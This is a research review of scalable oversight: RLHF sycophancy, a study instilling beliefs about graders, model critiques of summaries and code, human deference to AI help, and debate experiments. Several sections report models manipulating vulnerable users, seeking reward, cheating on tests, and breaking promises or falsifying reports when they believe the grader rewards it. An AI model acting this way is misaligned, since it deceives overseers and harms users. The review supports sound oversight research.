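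*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people ask AI models for advice about conflicts with others. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Training on such ratings would reward advice that makes people less willing to resolve their conflicts.

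Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving normally with everyone else, so the manipulation could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users.

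Feedback from users may create a stronger incentive to mislead than feedback from paid labelers, because labelers have instructions and someone checks their work. Chandna and colleagues think this distinction is important. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. The best-known case of such feedback going wrong is the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Chandna and colleagues doubt only that much can be learned from the 2024 experiment about training on labelers' judgments.

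### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A policy can learn a habit that evaluators like, such as quoting statistics, without representing the evaluators. It might instead learn to work out what will score well and do that. The second is more worrying for oversight, because such a model could adapt to each new evaluator and behave differently when no one is grading it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behavior also changed.

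They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds, had a language model turn each one into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained the model under study on these documents. They did this instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. In one document, a screencast script, OpenAI's graders treat list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, as a sign of expertise. The documents described only what different parties wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to copy.

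At first the researchers taught a model one party's preferences at a time, but this didn't work. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. So they trained two copies with opposite beliefs. One learned that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and that another party $D$, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

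$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f,\, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},\, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's output has the feature. If the first copy writes list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap.

The method mostly worked on models whose training goals the researchers knew. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified the party each version was trained to please. On three other kinds of coding task, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version slightly favoring the grader. Another organization, Redwood Research, had trained the same open model to cheat on coding tests, which raised the average grader gap from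 33 to 86 points.

The main test used four checkpoints saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For neutral matters of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor across 14 sets of tasks grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

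*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to finish the job. When documents had taught the model that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time and the early checkpoint 40%. When the documents had taught it that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, the rates were 9% and 24%. Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and about 2 in the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

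The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished as it had before reading any documents. When it believed the opposite, it kept its promise. It was evidently able to keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought the grader would reward. It might have looked trustworthy in an audit where it expected honesty to score well.

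These are strong results about one training run, and Højmark and colleagues say that other runs could differ. Most of the tasks were short and involved code. The grader in the documents automatically scored programs and was not a labeler or a reward model trained on labelers' choices, so the study doesn't test standard RLHF. It is relevant to the third question, whether methods hold as systems improve, because longer training made the model's behavior depend more on its grader. If a policy's behavior came to depend on labelers in the same way, it would have an incentive to exploit whatever they couldn't check.

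### Why training spreads a trait

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, complements these results with a theoretical framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework breaks down changes in how common a trait is during reinforcement learning into separate pressures that researchers can measure. It aims to identify the pressure that makes a bad trait spread, so that developers can change the cause rather than only penalizing the trait.

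A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which shows how selection can spread a trait. In a standard form it is

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

$s$ measures how much of the trait an output has, and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all outputs. $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies the output's probability, with an average of 1. The first term is positive when outputs with the trait gain probability faster than others. The second term covers changes in the trait within an output.

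Suppose half of a model's answers contain an invented quotation, and evaluators prefer those answers. If an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.8, the covariance between the multiplier and having an invented quotation is 0.1, so the share of answers with one rises from 50% to 60%. Invented quotations would become more common even if evaluators rewarded only good organization, as long as the answers containing them tended to be better organized.

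To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked 15 features of the model's internal activity over 20 updates, and froze the part of the model that computed those features, which made the second term zero. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in the features, even though the reward was not based on them.

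This explains how a trait spreads, but not whether reward-seeking will spread. *Physics of RL* suggests, using a simplified mathematical model, that more diverse training makes this more likely. A habit such as quoting statistics may raise reward in only one kind of task, while working out what the grader wants can raise it in all of them. If this is right, adding more kinds of tasks, a natural remedy for narrow bad habits, could encourage reward-seeking.

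### How regularly ordinary training does this

There is only weak evidence that standard RLHF reliably produces misleading models, and there is some evidence against it. In OpenAI's book experiments, training on the judgments of labelers who hadn't read the books apparently improved the summaries, so training on approval from poorly informed labelers doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

Reward-seeking doesn't seem to be inevitable either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work properly. The result is still a reason not to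 generalize from o3.

Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in its tasks at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. The low rates suggest that developers can suppress cheating, at least where tests can detect it. But they could also be misleading; Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly.

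A better test of standard RLHF would start with a policy that has everything it needs to answer correctly. Labelers under ordinary time pressure would compare its answers, and the researchers would retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changed, as OpenAI did with Reddit summaries. Other evaluators would then judge answers from each stage of training, and the researchers would check those judgments against an answer key the evaluators hadn't seen. If the evaluators accepted a growing share of wrong answers as training went on, across several models and tasks, we could fairly conclude that the method itself teaches models to mislead. Wen and colleagues have already done most of the human evaluation this test requires, and Chandna and colleagues have corrected much of the training setup.

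## Experiments with model-written critiques

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to find mistakes on their own. With critiques, they would only have had to confirm the mistakes that a model pointed out. OpenAI tested model-written critiques of summaries in 2022 and of computer code in 2024, and both times people with critiques caught more flaws. In later studies of other kinds of AI help, people often accepted the AI's mistakes.

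Most of this evidence relates to the second question, about judging what people can't check without help, and a little relates to the third, about more capable systems.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues kept summarization as their task but narrowed it to one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a single model on labelers' examples to write both summaries and critiques of them. In one example, a summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

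Labelers then looked for flaws in three kinds of summary of texts about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. The model wrote the first kind. A labeler wrote the second honestly, and the same labeler wrote the third with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. For each kind, one labeler worked alone and another saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which made six conditions. Both labelers listed as many flaws as they could and rated the summary out of seven.

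Labelers who saw model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. Most of these flaws came directly from the model's critiques, and labelers edited only 15% of the critiques they used. They may have accepted whatever critiques the model produced. The flaws planted in misleading summaries are a better test, because the person who wrote each summary knew what was wrong with it. That person checked whether the other labelers had found the planted flaw and whether the other flaws they reported were real.

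| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of reported flaws that were valid hardly changed with critiques, so labelers didn't find more flaws merely by lowering their standards. They reported more invalid flaws, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23, because they reported more flaws overall. Even with critiques, they missed 55% of the planted flaws. The experiment was small, so the true gain on planted flaws could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points.

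The lower ratings are harder to interpret. Nobody had planted flaws in the model's own summaries, so there was no independent way to tell whether 4.9 was more accurate than 5.6. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, and a list of small objections might lower a rating more than it should.

The labelers could also do the task unaided in up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues describe the critiques as a way of making labelers more careful. That kind of help is useful, but people judging a summary of battery research need help that makes up for knowledge they lack.

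### Flaws that the critiques leave out

A critique can only help with a flaw that the model describes. To see how much the critiques left out, the researchers compared how well the same model could write an answer, estimate whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination), and describe the flaw (critique).

To compare generation, discrimination and critique on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to a question, then chose one of the answers in three ways. Choosing at random measured the model's ordinary performance. For discrimination, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. An invalid critique counted as identifying the least serious flaw. If discrimination leads to better choices than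 critique, the model's estimates contain information that its critiques don't convey.

On summaries, discrimination did lead to better choices than critiques, even though a person had filtered out the invalid critiques. The gap was about the same size across five models of increasing capability. Larger models may therefore still detect flaws that they don't describe, and a labeler who relies on critiques wouldn't learn of them.

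A less worrying explanation is that a model might recognize the writing style of labelers whose summaries tend to be weak, and rate those summaries lower without detecting a specific flaw. The gap also varied by task. Critiques did better than discrimination on addition and reading comprehension, where a program could check the critiques, but worse on a type of logic puzzle.

Another comparison is more favorable on the third question. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of summaries from the best models, compared with under 15% from the worst. But when their summaries had flaws, larger models were also more likely to write a helpful critique, so their critiques improved along with their summaries. Saunders and colleagues had trained these models only to imitate labelers, though, and didn't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement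 learning. A policy trained on the judgments of assisted labelers would be rewarded for any flaw the critic missed.

### Helping with comparisons

RLHF trains on comparisons between answers, so Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques helped labelers compare answers. They counted a labeler's choice as correct if it matched the combined judgment of five people working without help. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, while those written by the model produced small gains that could have been due to chance. Detecting any effect took far more labeling than they had expected, so they switched to asking labelers to find flaws.

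Judging labelers by whether they agreed with a group of unaided people may have been part of the difficulty. If a critique reveals a flaw that most unaided people miss, a labeler who takes it into account will disagree with the group and count as wrong. Comparing two answers is also harder than confirming a flaw in one, because both may have flaws and the labeler has to decide which matter more.

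Labelers also agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing the summaries themselves. By this measure, critiques were no easier to judge than summaries, although the case for using critiques depends on their being easier to judge than the answers they criticize.

### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved from summaries to Python code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Training a critic this way brings back the original problem, because a labeler who can't find the bug in a program can't tell which critique of it is right.

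The researchers solved this by having labelers insert the bugs. A labeler added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code, described it as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same labeler then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because labelers agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

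CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers attributed the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. On inserted bugs, labelers preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, the paper reports that they preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for CriticGPT's critiques over ordinary ChatGPT's.

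Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add to it. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The combined reviews had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though still more than those of people working alone.

Invented bugs were hard to avoid because a critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and also makes more false ones. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest value of

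$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score for the critique, $n$ is the number of passages of code it objects to, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favor longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two objections and a score of 1.0, and another has five objections and a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the short one wins, 1.2 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would give the best training data. Finding out would have meant running the whole of RLHF separately for each setting.

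They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had already rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the problem substantially lowered their rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, ratings fell that far only 6% of the time.

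The 24% figure is often the most striking number in accounts of the work, but it isn't directly comparable with the 6%. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. The second person's verdict is also a form of approval, in this case of the critique. Nobody independently checked how many of the problems were real, and OpenAI acknowledged that labelers sometimes made mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented.

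The programs were short and each bug was usually confined to one place, so the experiment is weak evidence about the long tasks that AI agents now carry out. More importantly, the researchers didn't train a new policy on the assisted judgments. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, and warned that this could fail if critics introduced consistent errors of their own. Saunders and colleagues hadn't trained on assisted judgments either, so neither project showed that the 2020 result, that human judgment can work as a training signal, also holds when people judge with a critic's help.

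### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

The 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues had looked even more encouraging, though it used no special critic. On the exam questions, people using a chat assistant scored 75%, while people alone scored 57% and the model alone scored at most 66%. Participants said they cross-examined the assistant by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately, or by asking for facts before mentioning the question.

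A second team, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They found that on the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average than those who didn't (4.5 compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't consulted the model at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model.

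A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose someone knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. They will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they instead adopt the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time, which was this model's score without special prompting, they will get

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

The calculation matches the result for people using the model without requiring that anyone caught an error. It assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model is as likely to be right about the other questions as about those. It doesn't prove that participants behaved this way. Wrong answers could also be more common in longer conversations simply because harder questions take longer.

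The strategy stops working as oversight when the model becomes more capable. If a model knows everything its user knows and more, the user will defer to it on every question that matters, and their combined score will equal the model's score alone.

Participants were also overconfident when they had access to the model. On the exam questions, it raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

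Bowman and colleagues' other task, on short stories, is better evidence that people can check a model's work. Participants asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the story for them. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on this task.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether people could catch a model's errors if they had plenty of time and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates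 again. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The research questions made no significant difference. Participants who received them got 73% of the answers right, and those who didn't got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all of them without any research would have done at least as well.

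When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and their confidence rose further, on average, after their research. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs.

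People can reasonably become more confident in an answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose there is a 75% chance that an answer is right, and that research turns up an objection to 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The chance that the answer is right rises to 78% if someone finds no objection and falls to 43% if they find one. But average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 71%, because people will find objections to some of them. The participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to not finding a contradiction, or took support for one of the model's claims as support for its conclusion.

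The participants' research had some value, since they moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But the topics were hard to learn in 20 minutes, and the help was mediocre. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. Better critiques might have helped more. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

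### How average accuracy hides deference

Whether AI help improves oversight depends on what people do when the AI is wrong, and average accuracy mixes those cases with the rest. Write $p$ for the share of questions that the model gets right, $q_1$ for a person's accuracy on those questions, and $q_0$ for the person's accuracy on the ones it gets wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$$

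Someone who always copies the model has $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so their accuracy is $p$. If they would have scored 62% alone and the model is right 90% of the time, copying it raises their accuracy by 28 points, even though they correct none of its errors. On two-option questions, $1 - q_0$ is the false positive rate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities separately, using 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another.

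In the first kind, Claude Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. In the table, the answer for each group of three is the most common answer within the group. The first column and the assisted figures in the last column are calculated from the other results using the formula.

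| Model and help | Accuracy when model is right | Accuracy when model is wrong | Overall accuracy | Model errors corrected per 1,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, no help | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 127 |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 71 |
| Gemini, no help | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 132 |
| Gemini, smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 80 |

With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. Accuracy still rose because they gained more from following Gemini when it was right than they lost by following it when it was wrong.

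Without help, people approved about 10% of the detailed robot plans that were unsafe. They approved 19% when given candidate answers and 15% when given smaller questions. They also approved more of the safe plans, so help made them more willing to approve plans in general.

The candidate answers were meant to give people alternatives to the model's favorite, which the display didn't identify, but this didn't work well. On the deception questions, when the favorite was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a candidate picked the right one. Another problem was that, for questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

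These comparisons have several weaknesses. The available records don't show that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. The researchers also scored people against answers the models had given separately, not the advice on the screen, and on two sets of questions those answers came from models with web search, which the assistants lacked. Neither kind of help was a critique, so the size of the effect might be quite different for a critic like CriticGPT. The formula also applies to such a critic, but neither OpenAI study reported how often people with critiques accepted wrong answers overall.

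Shi and colleagues tried using people's answers only where the model was likely to be wrong. Perfect selection would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78%, because people working without help were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. But across 260 combinations of confidence measures, models and kinds of help, even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than taking every answer from the more accurate source, people or model.

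### Evidence without a verdict

Assistance leads people to defer rather than judge for themselves when it gives them a conclusion they can't check. A labeler who reads that a summary omits the video game can check this against the story. A freelancer who reads an argument about surgery can check parts of it, but may be unable to tell whether those parts together support the conclusion. This suggests giving people the evidence they need to make a judgment, without telling them what to conclude.

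*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each sentence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how much the verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

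They then gave different groups nine kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences. Where the fact-checker was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdict scored 84% to 86%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so they did not improve significantly overall. People who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. This was the only kind of help that improved judgments where the fact-checker was right without harming them where it was wrong.

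When people with quotations handled the low-confidence sentences, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many of these participants had taken part in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they reported the result on.

Results from a later round suggest that practice was a large part of the explanation. By then, people working alone scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without giving them any help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate than having no help. Help that suits a new labeler can therefore hinder an experienced one, so a company would have to keep testing it as its labelers and models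 changed. Each test needs expert-checked answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to get as AI improves.

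## Experiments with debate

A labeler who reads a model's critique still has to decide whether it is right. In a debate, the other side can reply, so the labeler, now acting as judge, hears both the objection and the reply. Most experiments with debate bear on the second question, whether a method helps people judge what they can't check unaided. A few also bear on the third, whether methods keep working as systems become more capable than their evaluators, because the researchers varied the gap between judge and debaters or trained models to win debates.

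### How a debate runs

The early experiments used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. One side argues, correctly, that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and quotes the ship's worry that damaged passengers would displease them. The other side argues that the masters are bounty hunters, because bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed, and quotes a line that compares the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". The first side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and that the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. A judge who hasn't read the story can still notice that neither side has quoted a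 passage that mentions bounty hunters.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned this into a longer exchange. The judge first stated how likely each answer was. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

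$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives even odds and stops at once scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The rule therefore rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty.

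### Why consultancy stands in for RLHF

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who is assigned the right or wrong answer by coin flip. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, and cited the 2020 summarization paper as an example of RLHF. In both methods, one person evaluates what one expert says, and nobody argues against the expert. If labelers can't tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains models to sound truthful even when they're wrong. Consultancy simulates this by sometimes making the expert defend the wrong answer.

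Consultants argue for the wrong answer half of the time, but a typical chat assistant is wrong less often, so beating consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat ordinary RLHF. Later studies therefore added open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it thinks is correct. The chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues was similar to open consultancy.

One-sided argument seems to be a poor guide to the truth for people who are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which models argued for true or false claims. Among people with little confidence in their initial view, the models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but those people need help least.

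### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story. Quotations that writers had picked for each answer made the workers more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments didn't help further. In a two-turn experiment, judges had up to five minutes per judgment and also saw counterarguments. Judges who had only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also had arguments and counterarguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

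Michael and colleagues (2023) then ran debates in which the judge couldn't read the story. Their debaters included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and some sessions used GPT-4 instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger model debaters and tested both human and model judges. The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers. Its first two rows come from the 2023 study and its last two from the 2024 study.

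| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| GPT-4 debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judge | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People with unlimited time to read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, and Khan and colleagues' human judges came close to that without seeing the text. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges had seen only about 3.5% of the story. These debates were also shorter than consultancies. Judges in human consultancy scored −1.24 on average, which is worse than they would have scored by giving even odds and stopping immediately.

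GPT-4 was bad at lying, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. More skilled experts thus made consultancy less reliable. In contrast, judges did better in debates between people than in debates between copies of GPT-4, though this difference could be due to chance.

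Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness improved more for debaters with the right answer, but less accurate as consultants did. Julian Michael noted in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the consultancy result has a weakness, because the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) followed up with a better calibrated judge and models trained to win. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy, but training consultants did not.

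When the text is hidden from judges, debate works partly as a search for evidence, because almost any genuine quotation tells them something new and each debater has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. Judges in the 2022 experiments could search the story themselves, which may be why the arguments didn't help them, although those debates were also shorter and the judges less practiced.

The search also relies on software that confirms quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. This seriously limits what we can infer from the results about harder tasks. A labeler judging a summary of battery research lacks both the papers and the training to understand them, whereas a judge in these experiments could have understood the story if given it.

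### Judges with the same information but less ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They ran debates on nine sets of questions. Some sets were about articles hidden from the judge, while others covered mathematics, logic, science or images, and the judge could see those questions in full. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

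Debate worked better than consultancy throughout. When judges could not see the article, debate also worked better than answering without help for all but the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked even better than debate.

On text-only questions where the judge could see all the information, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not change significantly. The weakest judge did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate may therefore help only judges that are weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the judges had more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments, so these results could understate how much debate helps.

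They then looked at cases where the model chose which answer to defend. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted its answer even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges rejected many more of its wrong answers but also some of its right ones.

Debate's gains on wrong answers add little to overall accuracy, because the model is wrong only 16% of the time. Debate must gain more than five points on the wrong answers to offset each point it loses on the right ones. In these experiments, it left overall accuracy about the same at best. It could still be the better training signal, because a model that earns reward for wrong answers can learn to produce more of them.

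### People judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used topics from real science and technology that most people don't know well, instead of stories. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, but nobody hid a source text from them.

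The study had 507 human participants across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

The increase after debate is statistically significant, but it's weaker evidence that debate helps than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic. If the debate had only confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups of that size, the debate group's final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and its nine-point lead over the consultancy group could be chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and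 didn't have subject experts check them.

Other results from the study are more encouraging. When the researchers combined several people's judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups did not raise accuracy further. Participants who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across the two experiments in which people judged alone or before a group discussion, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among those who reported at least 75% confidence. A company could use such a cutoff to send uncertain cases for further review.

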